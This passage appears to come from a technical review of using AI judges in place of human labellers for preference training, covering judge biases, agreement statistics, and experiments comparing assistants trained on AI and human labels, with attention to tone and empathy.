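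Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias in that study. A better precaution is to have the same model write both answers, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* did, so that a preference for one family can't determine which answer wins. AI labelling often works this way already, because the assistant in training writes both answers. The bias matters more when a developer mixes answers from several models or compares an assistant's message with a person's.

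A preference for familiar wording could still affect the labels. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whoever wrote it. Such a judge would probably prefer "I am so sorry for your loss" to an odd but touching sentence about the father's tomatoes, even if the same assistant wrote both. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records how probable each answer is to the judge, so researchers can check how much of a judge's preference for its own model family is due to familiar wording.

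Using several judges is another common remedy. In *VoirDire* (2026), enlarging a panel from two judges to the full set raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10 percentage points on six tasks with binary or preference labels. Some judges deserve more weight than others, so *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability while combining their verdicts. But if all the judges like polished, predictable prose, adding more won't correct that shared preference.

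### Whether a critique gives the real reason

Judges rarely mention these biases in their critiques. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false dates to pairs of answers, marking one as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and then swapped the dates. On creative writing, this shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by 16 percentage points. False labels about who wrote an answer also changed verdicts. None of the models' written justifications cited a label as a reason.

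*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extends this work and finds that justifications do mention such labels, but rarely. The labels shifted verdicts more for creative writing than for factual explanations, and justifications mentioned them less often. This is a concern for critiques of tone, since a judge with no facts to check may rely more on whatever else is in the prompt.

A false label can also change a judge's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* had judges compare a summary by a language model with one by an older program, first without labels and then with the labels swapped. The study reports substantial shifts in explanations towards the false label even when the winner stayed the same. In its best remedy, the judge writes notes on each criterion, citing passages, before stating a preference. The judge can't edit the notes afterwards and has to score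 from them alone.

This remedy suits accuracy better than tone. A judge can easily cite the line about a better place, but a message may be cold because of what it leaves out. A developer can test a critique more directly by changing the fault it names. If the critique attributes B's loss to that line, the developer can delete the line and rerun the comparison. If B's chances of winning don't improve, the line probably wasn't the reason.

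A critique can be useful even if it doesn't give the real reason for the judge's choice. For example, a judge might pick answer A because it came first, then write that answer B's advice makes the message hard to find. If B does have that fault, a model can improve B by fixing it. The critique needs to give the actual cause of the choice only when it is used to find out why a judge prefers certain answers.

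Recent work on generative reward models mostly checks whether the model's reasons match reference reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, finds that rewarding a model only for correct verdicts makes its reasons match people's less well. Rewarding the reasons too reversed this decline and improved results on two test sets by an average of 5% over verdict-only training. In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues count how often a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. They report that the quality of the reasons helps predict how well an assistant performs after training, even after accounting for the accuracy of the verdicts.

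A judge that picks the warmer of two condolence messages because it is longer will choose wrongly when the longer message is the colder one. Checking the judge's stated reasons might reveal this problem earlier, but only if those reasons are what determined its choice.

### Accuracy and kappa

The usual test of a judge is its accuracy, the share of pairs on which it chooses the same answer as the human label. Some of that agreement is luck, which kappa corrects for:

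kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the AI judge and the person chose independently but each picked each answer at their usual rate. Suppose they agree on 70% of pairs and each picks the first answer half the time. They would agree by chance on 50%, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.4.

Now suppose that the judge and the person both prefer the shorter message 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, so the same 70% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.06. The judge has learned almost nothing about this person's preferences except that the person likes short messages.

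Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 84.9% but a kappa of 0.51 on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations in which human experts chose a winner or a tie. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about a third because there are three possible verdicts. That can't be the whole explanation, because an accuracy of 84.9% would then give a kappa of 0.77. Their accuracy figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. If so, the model usually agrees with people when they see a clear winner, but is much worse at recognising ties.

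Their results also test the textbook claim that AI feedback works better on objective tasks. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.49 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o instead scored lower on JudgeBench (0.31) than on MT-Bench (0.45). The claim therefore fits strong judges better than weak ones. Even for strong judges, the lower kappa on MT-Bench may partly reflect disagreement among people.

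### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Suppose every pair has a majority view, and each annotator independently matches it 85% of the time. Two annotators agree when both match it or both miss it, which happens 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). A judge that always gives the majority view agrees with one annotator 85% of the time. No judge can be expected to do better against one annotator's labels, because it can't predict when that annotator will differ from the majority.

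An AI judge can beat human-human agreement by more than ten points without having better taste, simply because it lacks individual annotators' deviations from the common preference. This is more troubling when annotators have good reasons to deviate. If 70% of readers like condolence answer A and 30% find it cold, two readers picked at random agree 58% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with a random reader 70% of the time, but it ignores the 30% who find that answer cold.

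Lee and colleagues compare PaLM 2's 78% on summaries with an agreement rate of 73 to 77% between people, and conclude that the model does well in absolute terms. The comparison also favours the model because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, which are presumably easier, while the human figure is an estimate for the whole dataset.

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, report average agreement of 67.5% between people and 66.5% between people and GPT-3.5-Turbo. These averages combine two tasks and two kinds of comparison. Judges compare either two answers to the same prompt or answers to two different prompts, where they decide which answer responds better to its own prompt.

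| Task and comparison | Between people | People and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, same prompt | 69% | 63% |
| Helpful dialogue, same prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Summaries, different prompts | 62% | 60% |
| Helpful dialogue, different prompts | 68.8% | 71% |

The model consistently did worse than people on summaries and slightly better on dialogue, a difference hidden by the averages. This is the opposite of what one would expect if AI judges struggled most with open-ended requests. But the instructions were to choose the more accurate, coherent and harmless answer, so the comparison did little to test judgments of tone. About 50,000 AI comparisons cost $100, while 2,000 human ones cost $720.

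*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a fairer way to decide whether a model can replace a labeller. At least three people label the same items. The test sets one person aside and checks whether that person or the model agrees more with the rest, then repeats this for each person. According to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), the model passes if it does better than more than half of the people. This compares the model and each person on the same items and against the same people, but a model that always gives the majority view would still pass easily. A pass shows that the model can stand in for a member of this group, which may not include anyone who finds A cold.

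Two judges with the same accuracy can make different mistakes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judge models differ in how much they value length and unique content, and warns that a single agreement figure can hide these differences. For condolence messages, a developer could ask several people from the intended audience to label warmth separately from overall preference, and have some of them label the same pairs twice. The developer could then compare the judge's kappa on warmth with how well these people agree with each other and with their own earlier choices.

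## What happens when an assistant is trained on each source

A judge model's agreement with human labels doesn't establish how much users will like an assistant trained on its feedback. A judge that picks the same condolence message as people 70% of the time might produce an assistant that people like as much as one trained on human labels, or one that has learned the judge's preferences in the other 30% of cases. Finding out requires training the same model twice, once on each source, and asking people to compare the results. Lee and colleagues did this in 2023, with PaLM 2 models that are now several generations old.

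### The same answers with two sets of labels

The experiment began with pairs of answers that people had already labelled: summaries of Reddit posts, replies in helpful conversations, and replies to requests for something harmful. The largest PaLM 2 model then labelled the same pairs. Each set of labels trained a separate reward model, which then trained a separate copy of a small PaLM 2 assistant. Because the prompts, answers and starting assistant were the same, any difference in the results should come almost entirely from the labels.

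For summaries and helpful dialogue, people ranked the assistants' answers from best to worst, with no ties allowed. The adjusted figures below estimate the results if both answers had been the same length.

| People preferred | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-trained over the starting assistant | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| human-trained over the starting assistant | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
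| AI-trained over human-trained | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

None of the unadjusted differences between the AI-trained and human-trained assistants was statistically significant. Length accounted for much of the gain on summaries, where both trained assistants averaged over 160 characters and the starting assistant averaged 132. Lee and colleagues adjusted for length by fitting a curve that predicts people's choices from the ratio of the two responses' lengths, then using its prediction for equal lengths. They call the method imperfect, since it assumes that the curve captures how length affects preference.

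For the harmful requests, people marked each answer as harmless or not, because many pairs were equally safe and hard to rank. The AI-trained assistant's answers were harmless 88% of the time, the human-trained assistant's 76%, and the starting assistant's 64%. AI labels clearly did better than human labels on this task, while neither source clearly did better on the others. But a curt refusal and a kind one both count as harmless, so the figures don't show which assistant was better at refusing.

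The tie on helpful dialogue is surprising, because the AI-trained reward model was clearly worse at predicting human labels. On pairs held back from training, it agreed with the human label 67.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the human-trained model. Lee and colleagues point out that the human-trained model had an advantage, since its training labels and the test labels came from the same collection. Some of its extra accuracy may therefore reflect the habits of those particular labellers, which would not help an assistant please the people who ranked the final answers.

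Given other results from the same work, a developer can't safely infer how good an assistant will be from the accuracy of its labels or its reward model. When the smallest PaLM 2 model labelled the summaries, it matched people's choices much less often than the largest model did, but the assistant trained on its labels still beat the starting assistant 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% with the largest model's labels. In a separate test, labels from the short prompt and the best prompt differed by only about two points in agreement with people, and people preferred the assistant trained on the slightly better labels 59% of the time. Yet the losing assistant's reward model scored higher on held-back labels (77.9% against 74.2%).

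Training produces many successive versions of an assistant, and the way Lee and colleagues picked one from each run may have made the two assistants more alike. They shortlisted four versions with high rewards, asked a language model how often each beat the starting assistant, and inspected about a dozen answers by hand. The language model's judgments therefore influenced the choice of the human-trained assistant too.

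Lee and colleagues also trained a reward model for summaries on both kinds of label together. People preferred the resulting assistant to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference wasn't significant. The experiment simply pooled the two datasets and covered one task. They suggest other arrangements that might work better, such as training on AI labels first and then collecting human labels on the improved assistant's answers.

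### What a tie can hide

Two assistants with a 50% win rate against each other can still write differently. Lee and colleagues read summaries from both and found that many were similar, but some differences recurred. The human-trained assistant sometimes invented plausible details, in one case giving the age of the person who wrote the post as 20 when the post didn't mention it. The AI-trained assistant sometimes wrote less fluently, with run-on sentences, and ended several summaries with "How do I get over this?" when the person hadn't asked anything like that.

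These differences would matter to a user, who may forgive a run-on sentence more easily than a false age when forwarding a summary to a colleague. To check the patterns, Lee and colleagues had people rank 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which assistant wrote each summary, and found no significant difference. Only a fairly large difference would show up in 70 examples, so the patterns may be real or may be accidents of the summaries the researchers read. The researchers made no such comparison for helpful dialogue.

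Even a large difference can disappear from an overall win rate if it affects few prompts. Suppose that one request in ten depends heavily on tone: condolences, apologies, a message to an angry customer. On these, people prefer the human-trained assistant 70% of the time, and on everything else the two assistants tie. The overall win rate is

0.10 × 70% + 0.90 × 50% = 52%

With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error around 50% is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 4.4 percentage points. A result of 52% is well within that margin, so the developer would report a tie. Shrinking the margin to two points takes about 2,400 comparisons, and even then a true rate of 52% would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time.

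Lee and colleagues had three people judge each pair, and their raters ranked about 2,000 sets of answers across all the experiments. People who judge the same two messages tend to agree for the same reasons, so having three people judge each of 500 pairs provides less evidence than 1,500 independent judgements would.

Picking out the tone-dependent prompts in advance requires far fewer comparisons. About 50 of 500 typical prompts would depend on tone, and the margin of error for those alone is about 14 points. A 70% win rate is 20 points from a tie, so a difference that was undetectable across all 500 comparisons would probably show up in these 50. The developer has to choose the prompts before seeing the results, since anyone who searches enough subsets afterwards will find one with a lopsided score.

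More data won't help if differences cancel out. If one assistant wins 70 to 30 on condolence messages and the other wins 70 to 30 on an equally large group of technical questions, the overall win rate is 50%. The same happens if half of the users like a brisk reply and half find it rude. Two identical assistants would also have scored 50%, because the raters had to rank the answers even when they saw no difference.

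In Lee and colleagues' test of helpful dialogue, raters preferred the assistant trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 52% of the time. That result could mean that the assistants did not differ, that they differed only in some kinds of conversation, or that several differences cancelled out. The raters did not score tone, depth or cultural fit separately, and the AI judge was told only to choose the "most helpful and honest response". The experiment is good evidence that AI labels could produce an assistant people liked about as much overall, but weak evidence about whether they can teach an assistant how to write to bereaved people.

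### Answers that people prefer but find less satisfactory

Asking evaluators only which answer they prefer can also hide a decline in quality. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Chinese and English assistant on labels from GPT-3.5. About 20 evaluators, who didn't know which model had written each answer, compared answers in pairs and also marked each one as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and helpful.

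People preferred the trained assistant to the starting one, with a win rate of 58.1%, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. Li and colleagues explain that most of the wins came from better style, including more detail, in answers that were already satisfactory. Some of the added detail was wrong.

Two of their examples show how the trained assistant's habit of adding an explanation can help or hurt. When asked what a $25 haircut costs with a 15% tip, both assistants gave the right total, and the trained one won by also showing the size of the tip. When asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the starting assistant gave only that line. The trained one also gave much of the rest of the poem and a long, partly inaccurate interpretation, and the evaluators marked its answer as unsatisfactory.

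The researchers traced the problem to the labels. People checked 500 pairs in each main category and found that the AI labels were right for 78% of open questions, 56% of maths problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the more detailed and polished answer, whether or not it was correct. This is the reverse of the textbook view that AI feedback suits objective tasks, and it fits the earlier finding that this view holds better for strong judges than weak ones.

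Their remedy splits the labelling of maths and multiple-choice questions into stages.

1. The judge model compares each answer's final result with a known correct result.
2. Every correct answer beats every incorrect one. Two incorrect answers count as tied, and the reward model learns nothing from that pair.
3. The judge compares the reasoning of the correct answers with each other, step by step.

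Accuracy rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice. The developers kept the basic method for everything else, except that they added some training pairs on harmful requests. They then trained a second assistant from the same starting point.

| Assistant | Satisfactory answers | Win rate against the starting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| starting assistant | 62.9% | |
| basic AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
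| basic AI labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| basic AI labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| staged AI labels, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

The test had only 240 prompts, so the staged method's gain over the starting assistant was five answers and could easily be luck. The decline with basic labels was larger, at 11 answers by the middle checkpoint and 20 by the late one. It also appears in automatic tests of knowledge, maths and programming, where the average score fell from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 training steps with basic labels but stayed at 47.3 with staged ones. The decline is therefore probably real, but the overall benefit of staged labels to users is less certain.

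The results for writing prompts are the closest measure of tone. With basic labels, the assistant's win rate on these prompts was 65%, while its share of satisfactory answers stayed at 90%, so the improvement appears to be purely in style. With staged labels, the win rate was 50%, even though the labelling method for writing hadn't changed. Each category had only 20 prompts, so a few votes could account for the difference. Staged labelling also requires a correct answer to check against, which doesn't exist for writing such as a condolence message.

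Li and colleagues didn't train an assistant on human labels, so their experiment doesn't show that human labels would have worked better. There is some reason to doubt that they would have, because the human evaluators, when asked for a preference, often chose the more detailed answer from the assistant that was getting worse. Training on those choices would have rewarded much the same style. The evaluators' answers to a separate question about satisfaction revealed the problem, and a developer can put that question to human or AI judges.

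### How much credit belongs to a stronger teacher

AI feedback can also look better than it is when the assistant first learned from a weaker model. Around 2023, many open models first imitated answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. Their scores rose at the second step, and developers credited the feedback. In 2024, Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* whether the models would have done as well by imitating GPT-4 from the start.

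One study trained several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek, on a fixed set of prompts. In the usual approach, a model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. For most models, this raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5 on every prompt. But models that imitated GPT-4's answers to every prompt, with no feedback step, did as well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the feedback added little or nothing. The researchers found the same pattern when they replaced GPT-4 with an early version of Claude.

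A model judge scored these results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, so they don't show what people would have preferred. The same model had also supplied the preferences used to train the assistant, which should have favoured feedback, but imitation still matched or beat it.

Sharma and colleagues explain this with a small simulation of 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. A strong teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the student close to the 80th percentile. Feedback on the student's own answers moves it up from the 40th, but the best answers hardly ever appear in the pairs being compared, so the judge can rarely reward them. This means that even a judge with perfect taste can't teach an assistant much about writing condolence messages if all the drafts it compares are stiff. The assistant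 may learn more from imitating one good message than from many verdicts on bad ones.

AI feedback can also improve an assistant without a stronger model as the judge. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same model as the assistant at the start of training, and it scored answers directly during training. People preferred the trained assistant 66% of the time on helpful dialogue. The assistant had no stronger model to imitate, so it must have improved by more consistently producing answers that it could already identify as good. Longer answers may explain some of that gain.

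Sharma and colleagues also warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback. People often write hurried example answers but can recognise better ones, so training on their preferences can make an assistant better than the examples it imitated. This gap is smaller for a strong language model, which can write a detailed answer about as easily as it can compare two. Human labels may therefore improve an assistant trained on human-written examples more than AI labels improve one trained on AI-written examples.

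### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Few published experiments train matched copies of a current model on human and AI labels for the same answers, and none described here measures tone separately. The April 2026 statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, come closest to a repeat, using two of the same datasets. They compared full human labelling with a method in which people correct only the AI labels most likely to be wrong. They report that assistants trained on the corrected labels did better than those trained entirely on human labels, although people supplied only 6 to 7% as many labels. If that holds up, some of the original human labels must have made the assistants worse, perhaps because they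 were careless or contradicted the rest. Labels still counted as correct only if they matched the existing human ones, so the method can't discover tastes that those labellers lacked.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulated most of their AI labels by taking an existing set of labels and reversing 40% of them at random. They then restored the original labels for a fifth of the pairs. In a dialogue test at a low-randomness setting, judged by GPT-4o-mini, an assistant trained on this mixture without correction won 55.3% of comparisons with reference answers, against 68.0% for one trained on the clean labels. A correction method that used the restored labels to estimate the errors recovered nearly all of the loss.

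However, randomly reversing labels is a poor imitation of a real judge's bias. If 70% of people prefer answer A, reversing 40% of the labels at random still leaves 54% of them favouring A (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%). A judge model biased towards bulleted lists could favour the list even when 70% of people prefer the plain message. Xia and colleagues also ran a test in which a small Qwen model supplied the flawed labels. But a larger Qwen model stood in for the human labellers and then graded the results, so the test shows how well an assistant can learn the larger model's preferences.

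The most recent comparison, *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), compares human and synthetic data on a fixed budget. The researchers trained three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on either human preference data, at an estimated $1.30 per example, or conversations that one model wrote and another labelled, at one or two cents each. With $1,000, a developer gets 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones for helpfulness.

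Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget where both were tested. On helpfulness, most of the gain from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, adding more 

made little difference or made one of the models worse. Human data from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 project barely helped below $1,000, but results kept improving as spending rose. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, human data beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models. On summaries, it never matched synthetic data. Splitting $13,000 between the two sources didn't help. For Llama, mixed data gave win rates on summaries of 52 to 56%, compared with 59% for human data alone and 72% for the best synthetic run.

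A developer with $400 should probably take this result seriously, but the experiment compares whole datasets, which differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers in its dataset and then trained on the preferences. The human-labelled summaries come from a 2020 dataset, so the models trained on them imitated much older writing. Sharma and colleagues' point about teachers applies here, because part of the synthetic data's lead may come from better answers to copy. That part would remain if people had labelled the same synthetic pairs. The human datasets also differed greatly from each other, and one widely used source did much worse than another even after cleaning.

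A model, gpt-oss-20b, chose the winners. Banerjee and colleagues checked it against two members of their own team on 50 helpfulness comparisons. It agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while they agreed with each other 80% of the time. That level of agreement is reasonable for judging overall quality. But if the judge and the model that labelled the synthetic data share a preference, such as for thorough answers with little warmth, the judge would favour assistants trained on that data for having learned it.

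## Judging tone and writing style

An assistant trained on a judge model's labels learns the judge's preferences, so developers need to know what those preferences are. Most researchers test judges for preferences they already suspect. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) instead used a method that finds preferences without researchers having to guess them first.

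### What sways a judge model

The study took 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already compared, from Chatbot Arena and two similar collections, PRISM and Community Alignment. It dropped prompts with an objectively correct answer, which left mostly requests for advice, opinions and creative writing. Three judge models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) then picked a winner in each pair. The study used a five-step analysis to find what drove their verdicts.

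1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its content. Subtracting one list from the other represents how the two answers differ.
2. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns 32 recurring kinds of difference and describes each pair using only a few of them.
3. GPT-5.1 reads the five pairs that show a difference most strongly and describes it in words.
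4. A smaller model checks the description against 100 other pairs. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed.
5. A regression estimates how much more often an answer wins when it has the quality than when its rival does, adjusting for length.

All three AI judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty.

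Wedgwood and colleagues also conclude that judges value empathy more than people do, and that people value personal growth more than judges do. Both groups preferred answers about emotions, empathy or spirituality to answers about growth, challenge and resilience, but the judges' preference was stronger by at least seven percentage points. So neither group would often pick a condolence message saying that grief makes people stronger. Training on the judges' labels is more likely than training on people's labels to produce an assistant that offers sympathy to someone who wanted a push. The description also combines empathy with spirituality, so we can't tell from it whether judges would like answer B's line about a better place.

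Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge to disfavour answers that take a personal stance without a reminder that an AI wrote them.

These 32 differences explain only a small part of the verdicts. They predicted the judges' choices with a score of 0.61 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A method that learned directly from the verdicts scored 0.81 to 0.84, but it produced few differences that anyone could put into words.

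Each judge agreed with people on 68 to 70.5% of pairs and with the other two judges on about 82%. Inconsistent human labels probably explain part of that gap, but preferences the judges share, such as the one for concreteness, could also contribute.

### An agreement rate below chance

Wedgwood and colleagues also ran GPT-5.1 on 10,418 pairs of comments from two Reddit forums, one for legal advice and one for questions about academic life. GPT-5.1's preferences matched the human preferences, which came from Reddit users' votes, only about 30% of the time.

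A judge with no sense of good advice would score about 50%, the same as a coin toss, and with this many pairs the margin of error is about one point. To score 30%, a judge has to detect something that separates winning comments from losing ones and then usually pick the losers.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of creative writing, points out that Reddit votes mix preference with popularity and timing. But if popularity and timing only add noise, they can't explain the 30% agreement between GPT-5.1 and voters. Suppose GPT-5.1 agrees with voters on 70% of the pairs where they vote on quality, and votes on the other pairs are random. Overall agreement would then fall between 50% and 70%. Even if voters chose the comment GPT-5.1 rejected in all the other pairs, those pairs would have to make up 57% of the dataset to bring agreement down to 30%.

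Reddit users and GPT-5.1 might have very different tastes. The users preferred short, casual comments about academic life, while GPT-5.1 preferred long, formal ones. On legal questions, the users were more open than GPT-5.1 to lawsuits and surveillance cameras. But Wedgwood and colleagues also report that users highly rated automated messages pointing to outside resources, which seems odd for people seeking advice.

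Alternatively, somebody may have swapped the winners and losers when preparing the data. That would turn an ordinary 70% into 30%, and a dislike of automated messages into a liking for them. Nothing in the paper establishes that this happened, and Wedgwood and colleagues don't explain the figure. Reading twenty pairs next to their vote counts would probably show whether it did. Until someone does that, the 30% is weak evidence that judge models misjudge advice, and the findings about what Reddit users like are equally uncertain.

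### Empathy, by experts, crowds and models

Studies of empathy give a better test of tone, because raters answer questions about specific behaviour. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts, crowd workers and three models rated the same 200 conversations, in which one party describes a problem and the other offers support. They answered 21 questions from four rating schemes, both existing and new. The models gave similar ratings, so most of the analysis uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to represent them.

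The median weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between experts and the model, and 0.33 between experts and the crowd. Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the median rating of three experts, which is less erratic than the single expert ratings they compared with each other, so these figures don't mean that the model is as good as an expert. The crowd workers were compared with the same median and agreed with it much less.

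The results vary a lot by question. The table shows kappa for one of the four schemes, applied to 50 conversations.

| How far the supporter | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| encouraged the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| gave unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| shifted the focus to themselves | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| validated emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
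| paraphrased to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| dismissed emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The model agreed well with the experts on behaviour that is explicit in the text, such as asking a question or giving advice. It did badly on dismissed emotions, which may be the fault that matters most to someone in distress. The experts reached a kappa of 0.49 with each other on the same 50 conversations, so the model's low kappa probably isn't explained by the rarity of dismissals alone, although a few disagreements could lower kappa if few conversations contained one.

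One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts read this as dismissive because it treats a personal loss as something everyone goes through. One of four crowd workers agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more. Crowd workers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and Kumar and colleagues suspect the crowd workers gave supporters credit for meaning well.

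For one of the four datasets, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of the nine questions, the crowd workers' ratings were closer to those people's ratings than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd workers and the people who had asked for support may both have given generous ratings out of politeness. Even so, a model that reproduces expert ratings may be a poor guide to how the recipient feels, which is a reason for developers to be cautious about replacing crowd workers with one.

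*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) found a similar gap between model and human ratings of empathy. Participants talked to several versions of an exercise coach, one of them deliberately unempathetic. A judge model gave that version significantly lower scores on all three of its empathy scales, and the researchers thought the difference was obvious, but some participants rated it the most empathic. They may have misread the question, or a brisk coach may have made them feel understood.

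People also rate models' writing highly for empathy. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), people with a background in psychology and three models answered 101 Reddit posts from users seeking support. Independent raters gave the human answers an average of 3.7 for empathy and the models' answers 4.1 to 4.2. Such ratings may miss the templatic quality mentioned in the title. A person or judge model looking at one pair of answers at a time doesn't see the repetition, so a formula can win every comparison and still tire a user who sees it every week.

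Blind comparisons also miss how people react when they know an AI wrote the message. *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) reports that most people feel less heard once they learn that a supportive message came from an AI. If the bereaved colleague finds out that an AI drafted the condolence message, its warmth may count for less than the labels suggest.

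One experiment provides some of the better evidence for AI critiques of tone. It had 968 people offer support to a chatbot playing someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a death in the family. Among those who got only written feedback from a model after each conversation, 21.6% improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 9% of those who watched two short training videos and 2.9% of those who got no training. A model scored the conversations, but independent raters who chose the more empathic of two tended to favour the one the model had scored higher. The learners were people, so the experiment doesn't show that an assistant would improve as much from the same critiques.

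### Reasoning, nuance and rudeness

Human preferences about tone can also be unattractive. In PRISM, 1,394 people from 74 countries chatted with 21 models. They saw up to four answers at a time and scored each on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", then continued the conversation with the top-scoring model. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran the first answers from 7,960 of these conversations through Perspective, a Google classifier for online comments. It estimates how likely a text is to show qualities such as nuance, compassion or toxicity (rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion).

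The table shows what happened, with the other qualities held constant, when the estimated probability of a quality rose by ten percentage points.

| Quality of the answer | Odds of getting the top score | Score on the slider |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning and nuance | +11% | +13% |
| curiosity | +3% | −2% |
| personal stories | −4% | −6% |
| toxicity | +8% | −6% |

The table's percentages differ from the published ones, which are 18% for the effect of reasoning on the top score and 11% for the effect of toxicity. Kyrychenko and colleagues divided the effect of going from 0 to 100% by ten. Effects in this kind of model compound, so the table instead uses e^(β/10) − 1, where β is the published coefficient.

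Reasoning and nuance helped most on both measures. Compassion raised the slider score by about 2%, but most of these conversations probably didn't call for much of it, so the small effect doesn't mean compassion is unimportant.

Toxicity raised an answer's chance of winning but lowered its score. When Kyrychenko and colleagues split the conversations by type, the effect on winning was clear only where participants had chosen to discuss something controversial. The alternatives in those conversations may have been worse. If someone asks a blunt question about immigration and gives a rude answer 55 and an evasive one 40, the rude answer wins, even though polite answers in other conversations may score higher. The classifier may also mistake a blunt opinion for a rude one. But people who wrote toxic prompts gave toxic answers higher scores, so some users apparently like being answered in kind.

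The developer's choice between the two measures matters a great deal for training, because preference labels from these conversations would teach a reward model that a little rudeness helps, while the slider scores would teach it the opposite. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that reducing feedback to pairs loses important detail. Bansal and colleagues found something similar when they compared ratings with rankings.

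### Creative writing with the errors filtered out

In most preference data, the better-written answer is often also the more accurate one, so a judge can seem to judge style well by spotting mistakes. Ying and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut with WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative and practical texts. Its 51 categories include poems, adverts, apology letters and eulogies.

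Twenty models wrote five texts for each prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the prompt. Annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 means competent but predictable and 3 means original and fit to publish. A pair of texts entered the set if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

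On average, standard reward models picked the annotators' preferred text 52.7% of the time, and fourteen judge models did so 53.9% of the time. Both figures are close to chance, even though the annotators saw large differences in quality. In English, the preferred texts averaged 2.9 points and the others 1.6.

The reward models did no better than the models that judge straight from a prompt, so the textbook view that AI judges struggle with subjective qualities describes only part of the problem. Scores also varied widely around the averages. Doubao 1.5 Pro, from ByteDance, reached 68.7% in English, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%. On the Chinese pairs, OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0%, far enough below 50% to suggest that it tended to prefer the texts the annotators disliked. All of these models are at least a year old.

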